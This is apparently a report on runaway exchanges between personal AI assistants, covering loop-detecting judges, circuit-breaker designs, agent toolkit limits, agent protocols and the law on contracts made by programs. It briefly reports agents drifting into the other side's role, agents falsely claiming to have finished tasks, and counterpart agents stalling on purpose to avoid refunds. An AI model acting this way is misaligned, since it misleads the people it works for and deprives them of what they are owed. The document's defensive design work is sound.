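Drift, in which an agent gradually loses sight of its role, can be harder to notice than repetition. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer and seller agents negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. Sometimes a customer's agent started to write as if it worked for the hotel. The rate of drift ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting, and the problem typically appeared after seven or more turns. Counting settled points would not have revealed the drift, since 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal.

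In that study, a GPT-4o judge agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations. But the judge was given finished conversations and both agents' roles. Ana's assistant would have to detect a loop while the conversation was still going, without being told the other agent's role.

### Can a second model judge the conversation?

A second model that has taken no part in the exchange has not been influenced by its repetition, but it may miss the same things as the first model, especially if it is another copy. Khan and Khan had a model check its own recent steps at regular intervals, which took up about 11% of the running time. This cut repetition by about half on one logic puzzle, but the average effect on repetition across six tasks was close to zero. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states. The results were promising, but they had only 35 examples, which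 the model itself had labeled.

Larger models predict better than chance whether an agent's run will fail, but not well enough to be used alone. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, asked six models to make this prediction from a coding agent's last three steps. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. AUC is roughly the probability that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

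The number of steps alone scored between 0.47 and 0.53. These scores understate how well run length predicts failure, because Liang and colleagues compared runs that had already cost similar amounts. Overall, failed runs were longer than successful ones.

Judging also costs money. Claude Opus 5 produced the most accurate result in the study, but in that setting its checks raised the cost per solved task by 35%. Baidya and colleagues found that a GPT-5.2 judge cost about one cent per check on the booking dialogs. At that price, checking all 1,000 messages in the overnight exchange would add $10 to a bill of about $13, and probably more because the thread is so long. Small trained monitors are far cheaper, but an alarm threshold set on one kind of task may not suit another. With the same threshold, Liang and colleagues' monitor wrongly stopped 1% of successful runs on one set of coding tasks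 and 28% on another.

Results from a product in daily use are worse. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic check caught two. In another batch it caught none of 23 defects. The misses were mostly problems that, like loops, become visible only by comparing turns, such as an order that the customer confirmed but the agent never placed.

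The model was better at spotting faults than these results suggest. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used them. A maker could change the software to use these notes. A judge's tendency to mistake activity for success is harder to fix. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found this tendency when models had to spot agents that wrongly claimed to have finished a task. The judges took long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of completion, and livelock produces many such sequences.

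A high detection rate can also be misleading. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults that a judge could not detect from the text it received. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the faultless versions just as often. A maker that reports how many loops its detector catches should also report how many good exchanges it flags.

For now, a second model is best used to confirm an alarm from a simpler rule. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for coding agents, calls a judge model only after a rule has flagged a possible loop, and instructs it to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. *CANDID* (2026), for agents that operate a computer, withholds the rule's evidence from the second model so that the model judges independently. A second check should reduce false alarms, but it can't catch a loop that the rule missed.

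The judge also needs a description of what the exchange is for. To reduce false alarms, a change to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, gives its loop-detecting model the user's original request. Ana's assistant could likewise give a judge her instructions, but not Ben's.

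## How should a circuit breaker between assistants work?

Detecting a loop doesn't stop it, so an assistant also needs a circuit breaker. This is a rule outside the model's judgment that halts an exchange when it passes a measured limit and sets out how the exchange may resume. Software engineers and stock markets both use circuit breakers. No maker of personal assistants appears to have published one for exchanges with other people's assistants, so a design has to borrow from both fields.

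### Breakers in software and in stock markets

A software circuit breaker protects a program that relies on another program. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits the engineer Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making it popular. Calls to the other program go through the breaker, which lets them pass while it is closed, like an electrical circuit. In Fowler's example, the breaker opens after five timeouts with no successful call in between. Further calls then get an error immediately. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open and allows a trial call. If the trial works, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the wait starts again. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* adds refinements such as longer waits when the fault persists, a manual reset, and separate breakers for providers that can fail independently.

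A circuit breaker that counts failures would never stop two assistants that keep thanking each other, because every thank-you arrives and gets an answer. A breaker between assistants therefore has to count successful messages.

Stock market trading halts are a closer model, because they respond to how far prices have moved. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a government guide for investors. South Korea's thresholds are 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 20 minutes and are followed by a ten-minute auction at a single price, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

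The American exchanges took several attempts to set their thresholds, as they recount in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The first rule, in 1988, halted trading after a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, which was then about 12%. By October 1997 the trigger was 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.54%. Trading halted, prices fell further when it resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges then switched to percentages. Assistants need relative limits too, because a rule that stops bargaining after a $100 rise would be too tight for a car and far too loose for a paperback.

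### What to count and where to stop

The breaker should sit between the model and its tools for sending, booking and paying, and check each action before it runs. A tutorial on agent loops from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, requires this order because a later check finds the problem only after the money is spent. But the tutorial's code compares its limit only with the tokens already used, not those the next call will use, so one large call can still exceed the limit. An assistant should add a pending payment to the total before comparing it with the limit.

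| What the breaker counts | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic messages in one conversation since the principal last took part | 10 | The assistant waits longer before each further reply. |
| The same | 20 | The breaker closes the conversation. |
| Automatic messages to one counterpart in a day, on all channels | 30 | The breaker stops all automatic messages to that counterpart. |
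| Automatic messages to everyone in a day | 200 | The breaker holds further messages and asks the principal. |
| Price, compared with a reference | Double for a buyer, half for a seller | The breaker holds the offer and asks the principal. |
| Total money committed | Set by the principal | The breaker holds the offer and asks the principal. |

Hard ceilings, checks before each call, growing delays, trial restarts and manual resets are established practice in software, as are reference prices and timed halts in markets. The count per counterpart, the rules below for offers and closing messages, and all the numbers in the table are proposals that nobody appears to have tested on personal assistants.

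Ten messages at full speed are enough for the dinner booking and for the seven-round sale of the bicycle. Planning a wedding might take a hundred, but Ana would join in from time to time, which would reset the count.

A limit per conversation is not enough, because a timer can keep starting new conversations. If a timer starts a ten-message exchange between Ana's and Ben's assistants every half hour, Ana's assistant sends about five messages each time and would reach the 30-message limit for Ben's assistant after six exchanges, or about three hours. Counting messages across channels also covers a conversation that moves from email to text. The daily total is meant to catch branching loops and a counterpart that writes from many addresses.

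### Slowing down first

Backoff means waiting longer before each further automatic reply. If the first wait is one minute and each later one is twice as long, *n* replies take

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 minutes.

An assistant that waits one minute before its first reply and doubles the wait before each later one can send only 13 replies in nine days. Thirteen take 8,191 minutes, and fourteen would take 16,383. Without this backoff, an assistant that replied once a minute would send 12,960 in the same period. Nine days was the first figure given for the relay between the agents Ash and Flux, and it is probably mistaken. In one hour, the corrected figure, an assistant with backoff could send five replies.

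Ben's assistant doesn't have to slow down too, since it has nothing to answer while Ana's waits. If Ben's sends several messages in the meantime, Ana's should answer them all in one reply. Otherwise each message would get its own delayed answer, and a branching loop would still grow, but later.

Backoff alone never ends a loop. It also makes an assistant useless for anything urgent, because the wait before the thirteenth reply is nearly three days. With the limits in the table, the waits start after the tenth message, stop at the twentieth, and total about 17 hours. In the all-night exchange of thanks, Ana's assistant would send 18 messages by morning instead of 480.

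When a real deadline is near, waiting has the same effect as refusing. The American stock market doesn't halt trading for a 7% or 13% fall that happens at or after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. If a ticket auction ends in five minutes, an assistant that has used up its ten messages should ask Ana at once.

### Stopping at a price

To stop a runaway price, the breaker should hold the offer. Slowing the assistants down hardly helps, because an absurd bid does the same damage an hour later.

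The fly-book programs multiplied both prices by about 1.2684 in each round. From a reference price of $100, the price would rise to $127, $161 and then $204, so a halt at twice the reference price would have stopped the spiral in its third round.

An assistant should fix its reference price when the exchange starts, or use an outside price, so that the reference doesn't rise along with the current price. If the reference is the price from *k* rounds earlier, a price that grows by a factor *g* each round is always *g*ᵏ times the reference. For the fly book, that ratio is 1.27 with a reference one round old and 1.61 with one two rounds old, so neither would ever trigger the halt. Market-wide halts have this weakness because their reference resets every day. An index that fell 6% a day for 20 trading days would lose 71% of its value without triggering one.

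With a fixed reference of $100, the breaker would halt the bidding war over the concert ticket at the fifteenth 5% raise, to about $208. Ana might well want to pay that, so the breaker passes the decision to her instead of withdrawing from the bidding.

### Leaving nothing half done

When the breaker closes a conversation, ordinary software should send one last message with fixed wording, and should not send it again if the other side replies. It might read, "This assistant has stopped replying automatically. Its open offers no longer stand. Ana can still see your messages." The model should not write this message, because a newly composed farewell invites another, as it did with the shop agents Cash and Claudius. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents already lets developers return a fixed message at a turn limit and keep it out of the conversation history, according to its guide, *Running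 agents*.

The assistant can keep reading after it has stopped replying. It should store new messages for Ana and alert her if one is urgent, such as a note that the restaurant has closed.

Every offer should state when it expires, and a halt should withdraw any still open. Otherwise Ben's assistant could accept Ana's bid for the bicycle the next day, after Ana had bought another one. An acceptance and a withdrawal can also cross, as they did in the four American market halts of March 2020. The futures exchange CME manually stopped its own trading about a minute after each halt began. Around 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps, and CME let the trades stand. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began, according to the MWCB Working Group. Either policy can work if both sides know it beforehand, and an expiry time written into the offer is a simple way to tell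 them.

The breaker should let a payment that has started finish, or cancel it completely, and it should release any booking the assistant hasn't confirmed. LangChain's *Graph API*, which documents the agent toolkit LangGraph, warns that when an interrupted step resumes, it runs again from its beginning. An assistant that paid a deposit and then paused for approval within the same step could therefore pay the deposit twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each payment that lets the payment service recognize a repeated request and charge only once.

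### Who may restart it

In a software breaker, a successful trial call is good evidence that the fault has gone. A trial thank-you between assistants would always get a reply, so their breaker needs a stricter test, such as whether the exchange settles something that was still open. A model has to judge this and may get it wrong, so one trial after a day is enough. If it fails, the conversation should stay closed until Ana reopens it. A halt over money should always wait for her to lift it. Fowler recommends that staff be able to trip or reset a software breaker by hand, and a principal should be able to do the same with an assistant's breaker.

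The auction that reopens a market after a halt is a useful model for restarting assistants. The exchange collects orders and sets one price for them, instead of working through a queue one trade at a time. An assistant should likewise read everything that came in while it was paused and send a single reply.

The whole design fits in a few lines:

```
when a message arrives from counterpart C in conversation V:
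    if V or C is OPEN: store the message for the principal, and stop
    if V.sent is 10 to 19: wait 2^(V.sent - 10) minutes, collecting messages
    have the model draft one reply to everything received

before any message M goes out:
    if V or C is OPEN: do not send M
    else if M would pass the price or spending limit,
         or today's total is 200: hold M and ask the principal
    else if C.sent_today is 30: OPEN(C)
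    else if V.sent is 20: OPEN(V)
    else: send M and add 1 to each count

OPEN(X), where X is a conversation or a counterpart:
    withdraw open offers and release unconfirmed bookings
    finish or cancel payments already under way
    send the fixed closing message once, and tell the principal why

after 24 hours, once only (HALF-OPEN):
    if the stored messages raise something new: send one reply to them all
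    if the answer settles an open point: CLOSED, and reset the counts
    otherwise: OPEN until the principal restarts it

when the principal joins in, approves or restarts:
    CLOSED, and reset the counts for V and C
```

### What agent toolkits already limit

Most common toolkits for building agents already include some limits. OpenAI's stops an agent after a set number of turns, meaning calls to the model, not messages to another party. The default was 10 in a version documented by Tessl. LangGraph's default is now 10,007 steps, although the tutorial site Machine Learning Plus still gives 25. Google's *Runtime Configuration* describes a cap on model calls. Anthropic's toolkit and Docker's *Budget* also offer caps on spending. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* covers a gateway, a program that passes an agent's calls to the companies running the models.

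| Toolkit or service | What it can limit | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Turns in one run | 10 |
| LangChain's LangGraph | Steps in one run | 10,007 |
| Google's ADK | Model calls in one run | 500 |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Turns and dollars in one run | No limit |
| Docker's agent budgets | Dollars, tokens and working time in one run | No limit |
| LiteLLM's gateway | Model calls and dollars in one session | Developer sets the limits; call counts expire after an hour |

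These limits suit an agent that gets stuck on its own task, like the accounting agent that kept retrying an empty cell. They mostly miss a loop with somebody else's assistant, because they cover a single run, which OpenAI describes as one turn of a conversation. If each thank-you from Ben's assistant starts a new run, that run makes one model call and finishes successfully, and the next run starts with a fresh limit of 10. A night of 960 messages would be 480 short runs on Ana's side, none of them near the limit. LangGraph's default is loose even within one run, since an agent taking three seconds a step would need more than eight hours to reach it.

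LiteLLM's call limit can carry over from one email to the next if the developer gives the whole thread one session label. But if the count expires an hour after the first call, a slow loop can stay under the limit. LiteLLM's example sets the limit at 25 calls, and an assistant that made one call every three minutes would make only 20 in an hour.

A forum post, *How to Stop AI Agent Infinite Loops*, describes a setting that comes closer to what assistants need. The setting counts automatic replies since a person last took part and ends the session after three. This is one user's tip, not official guidance, and a limit of three replies would cut off many ordinary negotiations.

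The toolkits' dollar limits cap spending on computing, not what an agent promises to pay. They also do nothing about open offers. If a limit stops Ana's assistant and the developer hasn't arranged a closing message, Ben's assistant may get no answer. Its timer may then send a reminder, which starts a new run on Ana's side.

### One breaker for two, several for a group

In an exchange between two assistants, one working breaker is enough to stop the loop. When Ana's assistant stops replying, the loop gain falls to zero whatever Ben's assistant does. Ben's assistant may still send reminders, but they no longer get replies.

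Loops are harder to stop in a group. Suppose *n* assistants share a thread and each answers any message from another with probability *p*. Each message then draws (*n* − 1) × *p* replies on average. For six assistants and *p* = 0.3, the average is 1.5, so the number of messages grows. If Ana's breaker trips, five assistants remain and the average is 1.2, so the number still grows. If a second breaker trips, the average falls to 0.9 and the exchange dies out. If every assistant always replies, five of the six have to stop before the exchange ends.

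Breakers are still useful if one assistant in the group lacks one. Suppose five of the six can send at most 20 messages each, and the sixth has no limit but only replies. The five send at most 100 messages, the sixth answers each one once, and the thread stops after about 200. If two assistants have no limit, they can answer each other indefinitely, and Ana keeps receiving the messages unless she can mute the thread.

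If a circuit breaker halts Ana's assistant while it is holding a 10 o'clock slot on several calendars, the other assistants in the group may wait for that slot forever. Holds therefore need expiry times, just as offers do.

### Pressure near a known limit

A counterpart that knows about the limit may behave differently. In the alternating-offers model of bargaining, a known final round gives nearly the whole surplus to whichever side makes the last offer, because the other side can only accept or get nothing. For Ben's bicycle, that could move the price from about $150 to almost $200 or almost $100. Each assistant would have a reason to stall until it could make that last offer. In experiments that Alvin Roth and co-authors published in 1988, people reached many agreements in the final seconds before a deadline.

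Handing the matter to Ana at the limit removes most of this pressure, because she can continue the negotiation and no offer has to be the last. The owner can also keep the limit private or vary it at random, say between 15 and 25 messages. Strong models also seem less prone to waiting than people. When Liang and Xu told their agents that bargaining would end after ten rounds, the agents settled in about three on average. But both sides were told of the same limit, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do if it discovered a limit that applied only to its counterpart.

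The corresponding worry in markets is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to trade before it, pushing the price toward the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which this happens because a halt would leave investors stuck with shares they couldn't sell. The E-mini futures trades they examined from 2013 to 2020 fit the model. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, prices swung more and trading picked up as the market approached a threshold. A smaller study, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), examined a few shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the magnet effect of those limits was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of its own threshold.

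The American exchanges disagree. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020, partly because the index kept falling after each halt, to between 8% and 12% below the previous close. This is a weak argument, because a fall after the halt doesn't show whether traders had rushed beforehand. A study summarized in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a World Federation of Exchanges press release, provides better evidence against the effect. It examined trading just before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back. But there were only four halts, and the federation represents the exchanges that run them. The evidence for the effect has a weakness too, because prices swing more in any steep fall, whether or not a threshold is near.

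A threshold close to ordinary price movements more clearly causes trouble. China introduced a 5% threshold in January 2016. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. South Korea's 8% rule remains in force, but the halt on November 6, 2026, was the tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

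Ana's assistant holds no shares that a halt would trap, so the rush to sell has no close equivalent here. But a price limit can still attract offers close to it. If Ben's assistant learns that Ana's halts at twice the reference price, it can ask for slightly less, and buyers' agents have often accepted the first offer within their budget. The limit should therefore stay private, and Ana's assistant should not treat every price below it as good.

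It may also help to base the halt on how fast the price is rising. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues from theory that a halt tied to volatility instead of a price level weakens the pull toward the halt. An assistant could stop bidding after the price rises for three rounds in a row with a loop gain of 1.1 or more. That would stop the ticket bidding at about $134 instead of $208, but it would also interrupt many ordinary auctions.

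### Counterparts that trip the breaker on purpose

Some counterparts gain when an assistant stops replying. A company that wants to avoid paying a refund could have its agent ask trivial questions until the customer's assistant reached its limit. A rival bidder could do the same shortly before an auction closed.

Separate breakers for each counterpart, like those Microsoft recommends for independent providers, confine the damage to one relationship. Referring the matter to Ana also makes the tactic less profitable, because the company then has to deal with someone who has a summary of twenty questions that led nowhere. The daily total is more exposed, since strangers writing from many addresses could use up all 200 messages. Reserving most of the allowance for people Ana already knows would protect her ordinary correspondence. None of these measures saves a bid if the auction closes while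 Ana is asleep. To prevent that loss, she would have to give the assistant a maximum bid in advance and exempt that one bid from the message limits.

### Requests that people wave through

If a breaker asks for approval too often, its owner gets into the habit of saying yes. Little direct evidence of this exists for personal assistants, but the concern is widespread. freeCodeCamp's tutorial, which gives no data, says that reviewers approve polished output without checking it against the original task.

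The limits in the table should produce few requests. If Ana's assistant has ten exchanges a day and one normal exchange in a hundred reaches a limit, she gets an unnecessary request about once every ten days. If she had to approve every message, and each exchange had three, she would get 30 requests a day. Sending her every alarm from a loop detector would also be a mistake, because most alarms are false if loops are rare.

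The request should be short enough to judge at a glance. The tutorial's review screen shows the original task beside the result, and an assistant could similarly write, "The bidding started at $100 and is now at $208 after 15 raises. Continue?" If Ana doesn't answer, the assistant should do nothing. Her approval should cover only a stated amount, such as bids up to $250, so that one careless tap doesn't remove the limit.

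### Useful work cut short

Hard limits sometimes destroy good work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes agents that reached OpenAI's turn limit while using tools. The developer couldn't retrieve what the agents had already produced, and trying one more step caused the same error. OpenAI's fixed closing message prevents the crash but doesn't recover the work.

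An assistant's breaker can avoid most of this loss by storing the settled points and the last draft, so Ana can continue from there. The limit can also rise while an exchange is productive. Hui Chen, the finance professor who co-wrote the magnet-effect study, told Vereckey that a breaker should depend on direct signs of a malfunctioning market and not only on the price level. Chen saw no obvious signs of malfunction in the March 2020 data and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. An assistant could allow two extra messages for each newly settled point, up to a maximum of 40 because the model that counts the points may count too many.

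A mistaken halt usually just delays the deal while Ana answers a question, though Ben could sell the bicycle to someone else in the meantime. If the breaker fails to stop two assistants from thanking each other all night, the computing costs a few dollars, but one bad purchase can cost far more. The limits on messages can therefore be fairly loose, while those on money should be strict from the first offer.

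## What rules could assistants of different makers share, and who answers for a bad deal?

A circuit breaker on Ana's side can end an exchange with Ben's assistant, but it can act only on what Ana's assistant can observe. That may not include whether a person or a program is writing, or whether a request has already passed through five other assistants. A shared protocol, meaning agreed rules for the format and order of messages, could supply this information. It could also make a bad deal easier to resolve by providing a clear record of what each side offered and how long each offer stood.

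### What a shared protocol could add

If programs marked every message they sent as automated, Ana's assistant could answer Ben's requests and ignore his assistant's thanks, since no person would feel snubbed. If the mark also named Ben as the person his assistant acts for, one limit could cover everything it sends, even from several addresses.

A shared signal meaning "closed, no reply needed" would end the dinner exchange after three messages, if ordinary software on both sides acted on it before a model could write a goodbye. If offers also carried an expiry time in a standard field, software could refuse a late acceptance without interpreting any text.

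A hop count is most useful when a request passes through several assistants. Suppose Ana's assistant asks Ben's to recommend a restaurant, Ben's asks Cara's, and Cara's asks Ana's. Each question opens a new conversation, so a limit on messages per conversation wouldn't stop the loop. If each hop takes a minute, a daily limit of 30 messages from one assistant to another would still allow about 90 messages in an hour and a half. A limit of ten hops would stop the question after ten minutes.

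As with forwarded email, a hop limit works badly if the request branches. If every assistant asks two others, ten hops allow 2,046 messages. A shared message allowance would prevent this. If the original request carries an allowance of 20 messages, an assistant that asks two others uses two and divides the remaining 18 between them, so the total can never exceed 20. SIP, the main standard for setting up internet phone calls, has a related rule that divides a limit on simultaneous branches among the copies of a request. Software would have to carry the allowance from one message to the next, because a model that rewords the request might leave it out.

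### What A2A contains

The closest thing to a shared protocol is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google published in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates its first stable version to March 12, 2026. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that also looks after the Model Context Protocol.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires every A2A message to contain an identifier, a role and some content. The role is "user" for the side that makes a request and "agent" for the side that answers, so it doesn't distinguish people from programs. A message from Ana's assistant to Ben's would be labeled "user" even if Ana had never seen it. Each agent that accepts requests publishes a card with its name, skills and address. The card may also name the company behind the agent and carry a digital signature, but neither is required. There is no standard field for the principal,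 a hop count or an offer's expiry time.

A2A has a partial closing signal. Agents can organize their work into tasks, and a task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Any further message to it produces an error. If Ben's assistant marked the dinner task as completed, a thank-you addressed to that task would get an error instead of a reply.

But the thanks could continue outside the task. Ghumare explains that an agent can start a new task with a new message, and that the receiving agent can answer a simple request directly without creating a task. Courtesies are likely to be handled that way. A badly built assistant might also respond to the error by trying again, which was the most common fault in Hou and colleagues' search of published code.

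Makers could add the missing features without rewriting A2A. An agent's card can list extensions to the protocol and mark any of them as required, and other agents must then follow those extensions to make contact. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a format for bargaining that has separate message types for offers, counteroffers, acceptances and refusals, a fixed order of turns, and a condition for ending. Software checks each message against these rules before delivering it.

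They also tested an auction that would prevent the bidding war over the concert ticket. Each bidder makes one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, and nobody can raise a bid in response to someone else's. In 30 trials with each of two models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its exact value every time and the other did so only once, so a rule that rewards honesty doesn't guarantee honest bids. The seller would also have to agree to use this kind of auction.

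### Tools, payments and draft standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an assistant to tools and data, such as Ana's calendar. It doesn't set rules for conversations between two people's assistants.

Payment protocols come closer on principals and expiry times. In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google published in September 2025, a user signs a "mandate" that authorizes a purchase. The user can approve a particular shopping cart or give instructions for a purchase the agent will make later, and both the cart and the instructions must have an expiry time. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, similarly limits a payment authorization to one seller, a maximum amount and a limited time. These rules protect the payment but not the haggling before it. They also assume that the seller is a merchant that supports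 the protocol, so they don't cover Ben's sale of his bicycle.

| Feature | A2A 1.0 | MCP | AP2, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark for a program | Implied by the card, but absent from the message itself | No standard mark for mail between assistants | Payment record can show that an agent took part |
| Name of the principal | Absent | Absent | User's signature on the mandate |
| Hop count | Absent | Absent | Absent |
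| "Closed, no reply needed" | Built into tasks, but absent from direct replies | Absent | Absent |
| Expiry time for an offer | Absent | Absent | Required for carts and advance instructions |

Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has focused on identity. Chuang and Gustafsson's proposed email headers would mark mail from agents, and a working group called Web Bot Auth is developing signatures for programs that visit websites. Such a signature can show which company runs a program, but not that Ben authorized it to sell his bicycle. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and a draft has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it.

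The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols and to advance research on agent security and identity. Its early requests for public comment covered security, identity and authorization. This work could make it easier to verify whom an assistant acts for, but it does not appear to have produced a rule on hop counts, closing signals or expiring offers.

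### Why makers and owners may hold back

A mark works only if assistants use it honestly, and Ana may have good reasons not to. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, asks whether businesses will deal fairly with customers who send software to negotiate. A car dealer can decide which prices to disclose and through which channels. If the dealer ignores marked messages or answers them with worse prices, Ana is better off without the mark. Businesses can also benefit from hiding their use of AI. Pei, a researcher on the 2025 study of agents bargaining over real products, told Stanford HAI that it would help if firms were more open about it.

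Laws on disclosure offer limited help. The European Union's AI Act requires makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. It is less clear what the Act requires when only another program reads the message.

Dishonest senders can forge a mark as well as leave it off. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests digital credentials that a trusted issuer signs and a counterpart can check. A bank or an assistant's maker could use one to confirm that an assistant acts for Ben. The paper also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. Ana's assistant could prove that she can afford the bicycle without disclosing her budget, a detail that buyers' agents have sometimes given away.

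A company that doesn't want to pay a refund could abuse even a genuine signal by marking the conversation "closed" after its first refusal. The signal should therefore stop the exchange of courtesies but still let Ana's assistant reopen the claim or refer it to her.

The first maker to adopt a shared rule gains almost nothing. If it has 20% of all assistants and assistants meet at random, both sides follow the rule in 0.2², or 4%, of meetings. Those meetings are all between the maker's own assistants, which it could already control. If a second maker of the same size joins, the share rises to 0.4², or 16%, and half of those meetings are between assistants from different makers. Each maker therefore has a reason to wait for the other, although a large customer or a regulator could end the delay by requiring the rule.

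A2A shows that rivals can agree on a protocol when their customers want it. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Salesforce among the project's founding members, and Ghumare reports that more than 150 organizations support it. Microsoft (2026) presents A2A as a way for companies to open their internal agents to outside partners, and businesses pay for that kind of connection. Makers of personal assistants have less reason to agree on a protocol quickly, because their products can already reach almost anyone by email or text.

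### Limiting how far a shock spreads

Even assistants that follow the same message rules could pass a financial shock from one market to another. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compare this danger to the Flash Crash. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade. The more easily events inside it affect the economy outside, the more permeable it is. They expect the sandbox economy to be large and highly permeable unless people deliberately design it otherwise.

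They also propose a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If Ana could convert at most $200 a month, a bidding war could cost her no more than the agent currency she held, however high the displayed price went. Giving different communities their own smaller currencies could contain a failure further. Agents could also use such a currency to settle conflicts. If two assistants are trying to book the same holiday apartment, one could give way in return for a payment, which its owner could spend on something that matters more to them.

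This protection weakens as the currency becomes more useful. Restaurants, landlords and Ben all want ordinary money, and a shock can spread through every exchange into it. For a personal assistant, a spending limit on Ana's card is simpler and provides much of the same protection.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose three tiers of oversight. Automated monitors would watch trading and enforce simple rules, a second set of programs could temporarily hold suspicious transactions or accounts, and people would review the hardest cases. The monitors would need tamper-proof records of what every agent did. This system would give Ana's and Ben's assistants the common supervisor they lack, but it would considerably reduce privacy if the records covered dinners and bicycles. They recommend small supervised trials first, such as one managing a university campus's energy grid.

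### When two programs make a contract

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, explicitly covers contracts between programs. Two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The law treats such a program as its user's tool, so if Ana's assistant agrees to buy Ben's bicycle, Ana is normally the buyer. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article on a legal technology site, therefore overstates the gap in the law with its subtitle, "The legal frameworks don't exist".

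UETA also has a rule on errors, but it was designed for a person dealing with a program. Suppose Ana orders ten tickets instead of one from a shop's website, and the site gives her no chance to catch the mistake. She can undo the order if she promptly reports the error, returns the tickets as the shop reasonably instructs, and hasn't benefited from them.

This protection doesn't apply if Ana's assistant makes the mistake, because the rule covers only errors made by an individual. It probably also doesn't apply if Ana mistakenly tells her own assistant to buy ten, since the individual must make the error while dealing with another person's program.

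| What went wrong | Does UETA's error rule let Ana undo the order? |
|---|---|
| Ana orders ten tickets from a site with no chance to correct the order. | Yes, if she meets the conditions on notice, return and benefit |
| The site shows a confirmation page, and Ana approves it without looking. | No |
| Ana's assistant orders ten by mistake. | No |
| Ana tells her assistant to order ten by mistake. | Probably not |
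| Both sides agreed to an error check, and only the shop's program skipped it. | Yes, if the check would have caught the error |

The rule in the last row also applies when both sides are programs, and it gives a shared protocol some legal force. If both sides agreed to have their assistants compare every price with an outside reference before accepting it, a side that skipped the comparison could lose the right to enforce an absurd deal. The check would have to count as a "security procedure" under UETA, and no court appears to have decided whether it does for AI assistants.

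Where the error rule doesn't help, Ana has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. US courts may cancel a contract over one side's serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, unless the mistaken side had accepted the risk. A $13,150 bid for a $100 ticket should make any human seller suspicious. It is harder to say what a seller knew if only a program saw the bid.

### Trades at 250 times the market rate

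Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used a program to place orders there based on prices elsewhere. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine stopped this program, and few orders remained on the exchange. Other software then wrongly treated some customers' loans as inadequately secured and began buying ether for them with bitcoin at the best available price.

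That price came from a program run by B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when market data was missing, while the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, then worth roughly $3.7 million. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made completed trades final.

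B2C2 won in the Court of Appeal by four judges to one. The customers' mistake could undo the trades only if B2C2 had known of it or, under a more flexible rule, had taken unfair advantage of it. Since neither program could know anything in the legal sense, the majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended, from writing the code until the trades happened. The programmer had chosen the fallback price as a precaution, not to exploit a mistake. The majority also held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he believed such a trader would have recognized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

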